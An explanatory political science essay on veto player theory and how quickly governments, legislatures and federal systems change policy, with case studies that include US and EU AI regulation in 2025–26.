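Budgets avoid part of this problem because governments have to adopt one regularly, whether or not they agree on anything else. In a study that Angelova and colleagues summarise, Tsebelis and Chang examined budgets in 19 rich countries from 1973 to 1990 and found that countries whose veto players were further apart made fewer budget changes.

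Kathleen Bawn's work on Germany, which Tsebelis cites, shows how one party can have this effect. When the Social Democrats joined a coalition with the Christian Democrats in 1966, spending on the items they favoured rose significantly. That spending stayed level after 1969, even though the Social Democrats had become the main party in a new coalition with the liberal FDP. Veto player theory would predict this if the FDP wanted to reduce spending.

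Blais, Kim and Foucault (2010) compare this theory with another common one, which says that coalitions spend too much. If each party runs its own ministries and none will refuse another's demands, total spending should rise. If each party can veto the overall budget, spending should be hard to move in either direction. Tsebelis points to evidence on deficits that favours the veto player theory. Robert Franzese found that rich countries with many veto players tended to keep their existing pattern. Italy, with high debt, kept running high deficits, while Switzerland, with low debt, kept its deficits low. Single-party governments could move away from the pattern they inherited.

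Having many veto players therefore does not imply high or low spending. Jahn (2013), in *The Veto Player Approach in Macro-Comparative Politics*, stresses that the theory cannot predict the direction of change. He also points out that unemployment, trade and population trends can shift the status quo without anyone deciding to change it. Pension spending, for example, rises as a population ages even if the law stays the same, so changes in spending are a poor measure of changes in policy unless researchers can separate the effects of policy decisions from those of outside trends.

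Vetoes may also affect the pattern of change over time. Breunig studied budgets in Denmark, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States from 1964 to 1999 and found that shifts in politicians' attention explained cuts and increases better than parties' preferences did. The difficulty of getting a decision through institutions made the shifts larger. This could produce a "punctuation", which is a large, sudden policy change after a long period of little change.

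The childcare example shows how that might happen. With the state's share at 72 per cent, the three parties could agree only on a small cut, and if passing a law took much effort, they might not bother. If rising costs then pushed the share to 90 per cent while the law stayed the same, they could agree on a much larger cut. The system would seem incapable of change to an observer who looked only at the years before the cut, and very fast to one who looked only at the year of the cut.

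### Adapting to a crisis and undoing a reform

Tsebelis's term "policy stability" covers two kinds of inertia that people usually value differently. A country may be unable to respond to a crisis, or it may be unable to reverse the previous government's reforms after every election. Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010), in *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, separate the two by calling a policy adaptable if it responds adequately to economic shocks and stable if it does not change for other reasons.

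Tommasi and colleagues compared countries, allowing for income, region and legal tradition, and found no trade-off between policy stability and adaptability. If vetoes simply made all change harder, countries with more stable policies should be less adaptable. Higher scores on Henisz's measure of veto players were not associated with less adaptability either. They give the example of Chile, whose policies are more credible than Argentina's and which also seems better at adjusting them after a shock.

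Their explanation starts from the fear of losing power. A party that governs alone today but expects its rivals to govern tomorrow may write its policy into the constitution or a treaty so that the rivals cannot change it. The policy then stays in place even if a crisis makes it harmful to everyone. If several parties must agree in each period, each is more likely to have a say later and so has less reason to make policy hard to change. Parties that expect to bargain with each other for years may also let each other adjust policy in a crisis, because any party that exploited the crisis would lose the others' cooperation later.

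The models show that more vetoes can make a country more adaptable, but there is little evidence that they do. A country with trusted courts and a capable civil service might have both stable and adaptable policies for reasons unrelated to vetoes. Angelova and colleagues' recession result does not settle the question either. Their main models estimate the effects of recession and disagreement separately, so they do not show whether a recession leads to fewer reforms when the governing parties are far apart.

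Case studies suggest that vetoes sometimes change the content of a reform without stopping it. Ganghof cites Giuliano Bonoli's work on European pensions. Every country Bonoli studied passed a reform, but governments made more concessions where there were more vetoes. Ganghof also cites Joel Hellman, who found that among countries leaving communism, those with more parties in government changed policy more. Concessions may take time to negotiate, but they can also give possible opponents a reason to keep the reform.

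### Constitutional amendments

The rules for amending a constitution normally state whose agreement an amendment needs, which makes it easier to tell who has a veto. In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, Tsebelis (2022) scored the rules of 94 democracies and took account of how significant each amendment was. He concluded that flexible rules are necessary for significant amendments but do not guarantee them. Many researchers had previously concluded that strict rules made little or no difference.

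Significant amendments should be consistently rare under strict rules, but a country with flexible rules may pass many or none, depending on whether anyone wants them. Comparing averages can miss this pattern because some flexible constitutions also go unchanged, which helps explain why earlier research found so little. Tsebelis therefore used a model that allows the spread of results to vary among countries, and it fitted better when he considered more significant amendments.

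Tsebelis (2025), in *Changing the Rules*, argues that amendments happen when the existing rules stop a wide range of actors from getting what they want. He rejects the view that culture or unwritten rules determine when amendments happen, drawing on case studies and evidence from over 100 democracies. According to the publisher's description, strict rules are a necessary condition for amendments to be rare and minor. That reverses the earlier claim and is harder to defend, because a country with easy rules may have few amendments because nobody wants to change anything.

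Neither version predicts how long an amendment will take. If everyone who must consent already agrees, even a strict procedure may be quick, as it was when India's states ratified the GST amendment.

### What one can predict about speed

A rough estimate based on figures from Angelova and colleagues is that a minimal winning cabinet with the narrowest ideological range would complete a reform about every 17 days, and one with the widest range about every 26 days. These are average gaps between reforms. An individual reform may take far longer, because a government can work on many at once.

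The electoral cycle also helps predict when reforms will happen. Angelova and colleagues found about 9 per cent more reforms for each additional year left before the next scheduled election, and about 20 per cent fewer in election years. In a West European democracy, a forecaster would therefore expect the most reforms early in a new government's term, especially if it disagrees with its predecessor or takes office in a recession. The forecast for a particular proposal depends heavily on whether the cabinet has already agreed on a bill. If it has, Däubler's results suggest that the bill will probably pass, and that the number of governing parties will do little to predict how long parliament takes. His data can't be used to estimate how long the cabinet will bargain before it agrees.

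Most of this evidence comes from rich democracies, and the studies of constitutional amendments cover only democracies. The estimate for the least divided cabinets may not hold for a ruler whom nobody can overrule, even though such a ruler would have an ideological range of zero. Those cabinets were single-party governments such as Margaret Thatcher's, which had to get their bills through parliament and face an election within five years. Nobody can tell from the figures how many reforms these governments would have carried out without those constraints, or how long the reforms would have lasted.

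## Presidents, parliaments and what an executive can do alone

Thatcher's governments needed only their own party's support to pass laws, because the majority party in the House of Commons is the only veto player in Britain. Voters elect the Commons, and the leader of the party that wins a majority there becomes prime minister. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot stop them, and by convention the monarch always assents.

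A governing party's legislators can still refuse to follow their leader. In July 2025, Keir Starmer's Labour government had a majority of more than 150 and did not have to bargain with another party, yet on the day of the vote it dropped planned cuts to a disability benefit because too many Labour MPs opposed them.

Partners in a coalition government have to bargain because each is normally a veto player. Germany's Social Democrats, Greens and liberal FDP governed together from December 2021. In November 2024 they could not agree on a budget, the chancellor dismissed the FDP's finance minister, and the coalition broke up. Voters elected a new parliament three months later. In a parliamentary system, a deadlock can bring down the government and lead to new veto players.

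When a president and a legislature with fixed terms disagree, the status quo stays until one of them gives way or loses an election. They also answer to different voters. Americans elect a president every four years through state-by-state contests, the whole House every two years by district, and a third of the Senate every two years for six-year terms. The midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats control of Congress from January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026), while Donald Trump, a Republican, has two more years as president. A British prime minister who lost the Commons so clearly would normally lose office too.

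How much a president's veto matters depends on how many legislators it takes to override it. If a simple majority is enough, the veto only delays a bill. Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga (2009), in *Veto players in presidential regimes*, also distinguish a package veto, where the president must accept or reject the whole bill, from an item veto, where the president can strike out parts. In their model, an item veto makes change harder because legislators can no longer win the president's consent to one part of a bill by giving way on another. Suppose a president's ideal point is 3 units from the status quo on childcare support and 4 units on nursery places. With a package veto, the president accepts anything in a circle of radius 5, an area of about 79. With an item veto, the president strikes out any part that is worse than the status quo, which leaves a rectangle of 6 by 8, an area of 48.

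### The pivotal voters in Congress

American presidents have only the package veto, and Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to override it. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, although appointments and some tax and spending bills need only a majority. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Keith Krehbiel built a model of American lawmaking from these rules. He reasoned that the outcome depends on "pivots", the legislators whose votes complete the required number.

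In a hypothetical Senate, senator 1 wants the federal government to pay 1 per cent of childcare costs, senator 2 wants 2 per cent, and so on up to senator 100. The president wants 90 per cent. Krehbiel treats Congress as a single chamber, so this example omits the House. He has the member in the middle make the proposal, which here is about 50 per cent.

Raising the share takes 60 votes. The 60 senators who most want an increase are numbers 41 to 100, so no increase can pass unless senator 41 agrees. The president will veto almost any cut, so lowering the share takes 67 votes. The 67 senators who most want a cut are numbers 1 to 67, so senator 67 has to agree. If the share is between the levels that senators 41 and 67 prefer, senator 41 refuses any increase and senator 67 refuses any cut. Krehbiel calls this range the gridlock interval, and it is the core under American voting rules.

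| Current share (per cent) | What Congress can do |
|---|---|
| 30 | Raise it to about 50, because senator 41 accepts anything up to 52 |
| 38 | Raise it to just under 44 |
| 41 to 67 | Nothing |
| 72 | Cut it to just above 62 |
| 90 | Cut it to about 50, because senator 67 accepts anything down to 44 |

When the share is 45, the president and 55 senators all want to raise it but cannot. This would be true even if those senators belonged to the president's party and newspapers described that party as controlling Washington.

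A change of president leaves most of the gridlock interval in place. If the new president wants 10, increases now face the veto and need 67 votes, so senator 34 has to agree. Cuts need 60 votes, so senator 60 has to agree. The gridlock interval moves from 41–67 to 34–60. Congress can now cut a share between 60 and 67, but it cannot change a share between 41 and 60 under either president.

This fits David Mayhew's finding in *Divided We Govern* (1991) that between 1946 and 1990 Congress passed about as many major laws when different parties held the presidency and Congress as when one party held both. Hughes and Carlson found that divided government slows bills. Both findings can be true, since the same laws may pass later.

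A serious omission from the model is party leaders, who can keep a bill from a vote. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue in *Setting the Agenda* (2005) that majority-party leaders block bills that most of their members dislike, even when a majority of the chamber would pass them. AI bills met this obstacle in 2026, when eleven cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Until leaders allow a vote, nobody can tell whether such a bill has 60 supporters.

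### How a veto can exist on paper only

When one party holds the presidency and both chambers, the president's veto may add no constraint, because the president wants roughly what the majority wants. This is another case of absorption. The 60-vote rule remains, but the president and the party's legislators are the main people who have to agree on anything a simple majority can pass.

If the leader also dominates the party, even that agreement may be a formality. In *Personalism in Democracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2021) tried to measure this dominance by scoring the leaders of the world's democracies from 1991 to 2020 on ten indicators. Eight concern the leader's career before taking office, such as whether the leader had founded the party, how long they had belonged to it, and whether they had held local or national office for it. The other two come from existing datasets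 and measure how far the party serves one person's will and how far the government presents the leader as extraordinary. A statistical model combines the ten, and the most informative are the leader's years in the party and whether the leader created it.

The idea is plausible because a leader who rises through an old party has colleagues with their own standing in it, while the members of a new party may owe their seats to its founder. Frantz and colleagues found that personalism had risen in democracies, and that higher personalism scores were associated with more polarisation and a greater risk of democratic erosion.

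Their index is less useful for predicting policy change. They left out how leaders treat legislatures and courts so that researchers could test whether personalism leads to attacks on those institutions. A high score suggests that the party will not block its leader, but it does not show that the leader's bills pass sooner. The eight career indicators also stay fixed during a leader's time in office, so the index may miss much of the change when a leader gradually takes over an established party.

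A leader who dominates a party still needs that party to have enough seats. Emmanuel Macron founded his own party in 2016 and won the French presidency and a parliamentary majority a year later. He lost the majority in 2022 and then needed votes from other parties for an unpopular increase in the pension age. His government avoided a vote on the bill by using a constitutional rule under which a bill passes unless the National Assembly brings the government down. In March 2023, 278 deputies voted to do so, nine fewer than needed, and the bill passed.

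A legislature can also give up a veto by delegating, which means passing a law that lets the executive decide a subject itself. Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga mostly leave delegation out of their model because they take it as a sign that legislators and president already want similar things. That is reasonable when the law passes, but the law stays in force under later presidents, who may want something different. Suppose the Senate in the childcare example passes a law with 60 votes that lets a president who wants 50 set the share. If the next president wants 90, the Senate needs another law to take the power back, and it needs 67 votes to override the president's veto of that law.

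### Acting first

With both the French pension bill and the delegated power, the executive acts and its opponents have to assemble the votes. Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga's distinction between veto players and decisive players is useful here. A veto player's consent is necessary for a change but not sufficient, while a decisive player's decision is sufficient but not necessary. For example, a president is a decisive player if they can issue decrees with the force of law and a large enough majority of legislators can also change the law without them. A dictator's consent is both necessary and sufficient.

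Unlike an extra veto player, an extra decisive player can only enlarge the winset, because every policy the player prefers to the status quo becomes possible. Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga calculated winsets on a grid of 2,500 possible policies and found that decree power was a key influence on policy stability, while the number of parties had mixed effects. These results are implications of the theory, not evidence about real presidents. They also expect policy to be unstable when there are two decisive players. A president can decree a policy that fewer than a third of legislators support, but it may not last, and the next decree can overturn a law that two thirds of them support.

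The American constitution does not give presidents a general power to make law. Terry Moe and William Howell, in *The Presidential Power of Unilateral Action* (1999), argue that presidents can still do a great deal because the constitution is vague about where executive power ends. Unilateral action is a policy change that an executive makes alone, by order, decree or delegated power. A president can decide on an order in private and sign it the same day. To reverse it, Congress has to get a bill through committees, win 60 votes in the Senate and probably override a veto, and its members usually care more about their own voters than about defending Congress as an institution. Moe and Howell found that Congress very rarely passed a law to overturn an order.

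Howell developed the argument in *Power without Persuasion* (2003). The title is a reply to Richard Neustadt, who argued in 1960 that a president's power is mainly the power to persuade other politicians. In Howell's account, a president who can act alone only has to avoid provoking enough of them to reverse the decision.

Suppose the share in the childcare example is 55 and no bill to change it can pass, but the president, who wants 90, can set it by order. The president's best choice is 67, because Congress would need senator 67's vote to reverse it, and that senator would already have the policy he or she wants. If the president chose 75 instead, 67 senators would prefer a cut to just above 59 and could pass it over a veto.

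If the next president wants a share of 10, the same reasoning leads them to set it at 34, and Congress cannot reverse that either. A third president who wants 90 would move it back to 67. If these three presidents had needed a law, the share would have stayed at 55 throughout. Orders therefore produce faster and larger changes than laws. The gridlock interval prevents Congress from reversing these changes, so they last until a president with different views takes office.

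Presidents have limited freedom to act alone. An order needs some basis in the constitution or an existing law, courts may suspend it, and only Congress can provide new money. Howell found that presidents issued fewer significant orders when the other party controlled Congress, although one might expect a president facing opposition to issue more. A hostile Congress can retaliate through budgets and investigations even when it cannot repeal the order.

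### American AI policy in 2026

AI policy in the United States has followed this pattern closely. President Biden signed a broad order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025, within days of taking office. Congress had no part in either decision. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump called the revoked policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

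Trump then changed direction himself on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to share their most advanced models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called it a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach and noted that Trump had recently backed away from an earlier draft. The order was voluntary and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

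The arrangement soon looked less voluntary. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports both this claim and a White House official's reply that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. The administration finished a framework for testing models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the result as a "de facto" licensing system but could not establish which models it covered.

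If these accounts are right, the executive gained something close to a veto over the release of AI models in about four months, without a vote in Congress. Companies may comply with a voluntary request because they expect worse treatment if they refuse, so the executive's power is hard to measure from the text of its orders.

The order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, did much less. It directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and similar documents. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording, and the new term covers the same technologies as the definition of AI already in federal law, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Changing that definition takes an act of Congress. Trump gave his science adviser 60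 days to draft one, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026).

Even the change of vocabulary was incomplete two months later, with some agencies still using "AI" on 6 December (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). A president can issue an instruction in a day, but thousands of officials have to carry it out.

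On the day of the order, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX also signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House first published deadlines for the accord on 3 December, and Stan lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An agreement like this is quick to reach because it needs consent only from those who sign it, but any of them can later withdraw.

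Congress had passed none of its three main proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | No binding federal safety standards |
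| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act started with more Republican support. In July, Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored the original version, which promised uniform national standards in place of differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. Whatever his reasons, sponsors of any such bill face the problem of the two pivots, since a change that wins votes at one pivot may lose them at the other.

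In January, Democratic leaders will become the agenda setters, choosing which bills reach the floor. A bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as opposed to regulation. His shift in June suggests that he might change his mind, but signing a bill would mean giving up some of his own discretion.

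The September order changed a word, while these bills would create a regulator with power over some of the world's largest companies, so comparing them doesn't show that presidents are months or years faster than Congress. The June order is a better comparison, because Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the approach that grew out of it, and here the executive was clearly faster. But the next president could drop that approach on the first day in office, whereas repealing the MONITOR Act would probably take another 60 votes in the Senate. A law would also take time to come into full effect, as most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed.

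### A veto within hours

Legislatures are usually slow because their members have to agree on something new, but they can be very quick when they only have to reject something. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. Voters had elected him in 2022 and then given the opposition a large majority in the National Assembly in April 2024, and the two sides had been blocking each other since. Yoon accused the opposition of paralysing the government with impeachments and budget cuts. A military decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and soldiers entered its building.

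South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law alone, but he must lift it if a majority of all National Assembly members, 151 of 300, demand that he do so. Some members climbed fences to get past the police, and 190 reached the chamber. At about one in the morning all 190 voted to end martial law, including 18 from President Yoon's own party. The soldiers withdrew, and Yoon lifted martial law at about half past four.

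The members did not have to negotiate a text or a compromise, and the opposition had enough seats to win the vote alone. But a constitutional veto works only if the people with weapons respect it. The soldiers could have kept the members out of the chamber, and Yoon could have ignored the result.

The voting rule mattered as well. In February 2019 Trump declared a national emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. The House voted to end the emergency by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41. But American law treats such a resolution like a bill, so Trump could veto it, and did. The House fell well short of the two thirds needed to override him, and the emergency continued. Under the same rule in South Korea, Yoon could have vetoed the Assembly's demand, and its 190 votes would have been ten too few to override him.

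Impeaching Yoon required 200 votes, and the opposition had only 192 seats. On 7 December most members of his party boycotted the vote, and the motion failed. A week later at least twelve of them supported impeachment, and it passed with 204 votes.

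## How federalism adds vetoes and alternative routes

A federal constitution can give regional governments power in two ways. Under joint decision-making, regional governments have to approve national policy. German state governments do this in the Bundesrat, and the governments of EU countries do something similar in the Council of Ministers. Under divided jurisdiction, each level acts alone in its own field. American state governments have no vote on an act of Congress, but they can pass their own laws on many subjects unless Congress overrides them.

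Federalism adds veto players to a national decision when the national and state governments must make it jointly. Dividing jurisdiction between them may add none, but the country has no uniform rule until Congress or every state has acted. Divided jurisdiction also lets anyone who fails to persuade the national government try dozens of smaller governments.

### The joint-decision trap

In the 1980s European governments kept paying for a farm policy that few people defended. It guaranteed prices far above the world market, so farmers produced huge surpluses, which Europeans paid for through both food prices and taxes. In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf (1988) tried to explain why the policy lasted. West Germany paid more into the common budget than it received, so it had a financial interest in reform. But it had itself insisted on the high prices to protect its farmers' incomes, and by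 the time it understood the cost, any change needed every government's agreement.

The trap arises when member governments make central decisions themselves and each has a veto. Requiring unanimity does little harm when they first adopt a policy, because a government that expects to lose can stay out or demand compensation. Once the policy exists and leaving is difficult, it stays in force unless they all agree to change it. Any government that still prefers the policy can then block a replacement, even as the policy becomes less and less suited to changing circumstances.

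So far, the argument resembles Tsebelis's account of a status quo inside the core. Scharpf adds that the members may also have lost the power to act separately. A common market works only if its members give up their own rules in the fields it covers. If they then can't agree on how to handle a new problem, nobody can act on it, and a small country outside the market may do better.

Whether governments can escape deadlock depends partly on how they negotiate. If they bargain, each accepts only a deal that leaves it at least as well off as no agreement. If they treat the issue as a shared problem, they can look for the best policy and settle separately who pays. Scharpf thought this approach needed trust or a sense of common danger, and that it easily gave way to bargaining. When Germany cut VAT in 2020, its governments faced a common danger, and the federal government had also offered to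 bear the cost.

Compensation can save a deal, but it gets expensive. When German states divided federal money, they normally used a simple formula that treated them all the same. If that was impossible, each state had to receive at least as much as before, so helping declining industrial areas took extra federal funds. Compensation is less effective when a government fears losing its autonomy, or when the losses from a reform are certain and the benefits are vague.

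A government can also threaten to leave the arrangement. Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher both won significant changes this way, but the threat is not credible if everyone knows the country depends on the arrangement.

Scharpf doubted that the majority voting introduced by the Single European Act would make much difference, because governments would go on protecting one another's vetoes. The hundreds of single-market laws that followed suggest he was too pessimistic. *The EU's Decision Traps* (Falkner 2011) collects studies of how the EU gets out of deadlock in nine policy areas. According to Leiren, who reviewed the book, the most effective way is for the European Commission or the EU's court to impose a rule. The prospect of a ruling can also push governments to agree, because it changes what happens if they do nothing. In other cases, governments used vague wording, gave some countries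 opt-outs or split a reform into steps.

Leiren objects that most chapters cover only cases in which governments found a way out of deadlock, so Falkner's book can't show how often they remain stuck. Falkner also cautions that these ways out are often unavailable when a problem is most pressing, because politicians don't control most of them.

### How much the Bundesrat delays

Only some German laws need the Bundesrat's consent. On other laws it can only object, and the Bundestag can overrule it. According to the Bundestag (2026), the share of laws needing consent fell from 59 per cent in 1994–98 to 35 per cent in 2021–25. A constitutional reform in 2006 contributed to this fall, although *Die Effekte der Föderalismusreform I auf die Gesetzgebung* found that in its first 28 months the reform had freed mainly routine decisions from the veto.

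Between 1990 and 2025, only 45 laws failed because the Bundesrat refused consent or the Bundestag did not overrule its objection. The need for Bundesrat consent also appears to add little delay. In *Struktur und Dauer der Gesetzgebungsverfahren des Bundes*, Reutter (2007) found that in 2002–05, a period of open conflict between the two chambers, laws needing consent took an average of 168 days from introduction to publication, against 158 for other laws.

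These averages leave out bills that failed, and the early election of 2005 ended many unfinished ones, probably including some of the slowest. Reutter also found that laws tended to take longer in parliamentary terms when more of them needed consent, though terms differ in other ways. Merkel (2003), in *Institutions and Reform Policy*, describes how governments plan around the veto by splitting bills so that the Bundesrat can block only some parts. A low number of refusals is therefore weak evidence that the veto has little effect.

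### When parties remove the regional veto

The Bundesrat can be a serious obstacle or almost none, depending on which parties govern the states. It has 69 votes, and a law that needs its consent must get 35. In June 2005 the Social Democrats and Greens governed nationally, but no state was governed only by those two parties, and opposition parties alone controlled 43 votes. After the two largest party groups formed a national coalition that November, opposition parties alone controlled none, and by late 2006 the coalition could count on 47. The Bundesrat refused consent 21 times in 2002–05 but only once in the next four years, and that law passed later.

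Many states have coalitions that include one party from the federal government and one from the opposition. Merkel explains that such partners usually agree to abstain if they can't settle on a position, and an abstention has the effect of a no. In July 2000 Chancellor Schröder had 23 dependable votes for his tax cuts and needed 12 of the 18 that Merkel calls uncertain. He got all 18 after his government offered further tax relief and money for some of the states.

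By May 2025, mixed coalitions held 57 of the Bundesrat's 69 votes, so the new federal government could rely on only 12. Yet by 3 July 2026 the Bundesrat had dealt with 151 laws and refused consent to two, according to the Bundestag's *Statistik der Gesetzgebung* (2026).

Where one party dominates both national and regional government, the regions can approve a change within hours. In September 2024 Mexico's governing party, Morena, sought a constitutional amendment to make all judges elected by voters. The amendment needed a two-thirds majority in both national chambers and approval by a majority of the 32 state legislatures, most of which Morena and its allies controlled. The Senate approved it early on 11 September, and more than half of the states had ratified it by the following day.

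### Counting coalitions in the EU Council

The voting rule matters as much as the number of governments. Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs*, reports that when the EU had 15 members, about 8 per cent of the possible groups of governments were large enough to pass a law. With 25 members and the rules the EU had adopted for its enlargement, the figure fell to 3.6 per cent. A draft constitution with an easier voting rule would have raised it to 10 per cent, despite the larger membership.

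French and Dutch voters rejected that constitution in 2005, but the EU later adopted a very similar rule. On most subjects a law now needs the support of 55 per cent of the governments, representing 65 per cent of the population, and blocking one takes at least four governments. Taxation and foreign policy still generally require unanimity.

Tsebelis acknowledges that the calculation ignores what governments want. It assumes that an alliance of Malta, Finland and Portugal is as likely as one of close neighbours. If most governments agree, even the 3.6 per cent rule may not stop them.

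### One national rule or fifty state ones

When jurisdiction is divided among states, getting a policy adopted somewhere is much easier than getting it adopted everywhere. Suppose that each of the 50 American states has a 5 per cent chance of adopting a certain law in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one adopts it in the first year is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent, but the last state would adopt it after about 88 years on average. Advocates can therefore expect to win over a first state soon, but they would do better to go to Congress if they want a uniform national rule.

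States watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied anti-smoking rules in 675 American cities from 1975 to 2000 in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008). Cities learned from earlier adopters, imitated larger cities and considered whether smokers would take their business to the next town. In *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006), Shipan and Volden found that local rules made a state law more likely where health groups were strong and legislators worked full-time with plenty of staff. Elsewhere, local rules made a state law less likely, apparently because they reduced the pressure for one.

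AI safety law has spread from state to state. California's governor vetoed a bill on the most advanced models in September 2024. A state senator introduced a milder one in January 2025, and the governor signed it that September. New York followed in December, after its governor negotiated changes that brought its bill closer to California's law. Most leading American developers are based in California, so a law there affects the industry far more than the state's share of the population would suggest.

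The first California bill also shows a limit of this route, since each state has its own veto players. Companies that oppose regulation can lobby all 50 state capitals, but it is cheaper for them to get Congress to bar states from regulating.

### The contest over state AI laws

Under pre-emption, a national law overrides regional ones. Supporters of pre-empting state AI laws argue that companies can't reasonably follow dozens of different rules. Since 2025, they have tried several ways to pre-empt these laws.

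| Attempt | Who had to agree | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, in a budget bill | A simple majority in each chamber and the President | The House passed it on 22 May 2025, and the Senate removed it 40 days later |
| Similar language for the annual defence bill | The House, 60 senators and the President | Republicans revived the idea in November 2025, and congressional leaders left it out in early December |
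| Executive order | The President | Trump signed it on 11 December 2025 |
| Three-year pre-emption in a bipartisan House draft | The House, 60 senators and the President | Its sponsors published it on 4 June 2026, and it had not become law six months later |

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, a margin that exaggerates the opposition to it. The Republican Ted Cruz had championed the ban and negotiated a shorter version with his colleague Marsha Blackburn, whose state, Tennessee, had a law protecting musicians from AI imitation. When Blackburn withdrew her support, the ban no longer had enough votes, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

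State governments influenced the decision without having a vote. Seventeen Republican governors had written to congressional leaders to oppose the ban, although their own party controlled Washington. Party alignment removed the regional veto in Mexico, but in the United States governors of the same party defended their right to make law.

By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. After that attempt also failed, Trump acted without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. He could issue the order quickly, but it couldn't repeal state laws, so it only began a longer process of lawsuits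 and funding pressure.

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan sponsored the June 2026 draft of a federal AI bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, required regular audits of the leading developers (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

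In late November 2026 the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that no president or agency could erase state AI laws. It had contested every federal move towards pre-emption since the previous December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). By early December Trahan, who had co-sponsored the June draft, was backing a revised FRONTIER Act that would leave stronger state laws in force. Congress had not enacted pre-emption more than 18 months after the House first voted for it.

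This deadlock left the states free to act, unlike deadlock in Scharpf's trap, which stops everyone from acting. A ban on enforcing state rules, with no federal standard to replace them, would have moved the United States towards the trap, because a new federal rule or an early end to the ban would have needed 60 senators and probably the President's signature. Opponents of regulation would have had to win only once in Congress to block action in all 50 states for ten years.

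### Five years of the EU AI Act

The EU, by contrast, negotiated one law for all its members, the AI Act. The Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk uses and for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.

| Stage | Who had to agree | Date completed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The Commission | 21 April 2021 | |
| Governments' position | The Council | 6 December 2022 | 19½ months |
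| Parliament's position | A majority in the European Parliament | 14 June 2023 | 26 months from the proposal, overlapping with the Council's work |
| Common text | Negotiators for Parliament and the Council | 8 December 2023 | 6 months |
| Final approval | Parliament on 13 March, then the Council | 21 May 2024 | 5½ months |
| First bans apply | No further consent | 2 February 2025 | 8½ months |
| Enforcement powers over general-purpose models | No further consent | 2 August 2026 | 18 months |

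The 37 months from proposal to final approval were unusually long. Laws that passed at first reading, as this one did, took an average of 17 months in 2019–24 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). Parliament and the Council now settle most laws at that stage by negotiating privately before they vote. They adopted 86 per cent of proposals this way in the same term (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Adoption of OLP acts*, 2025).

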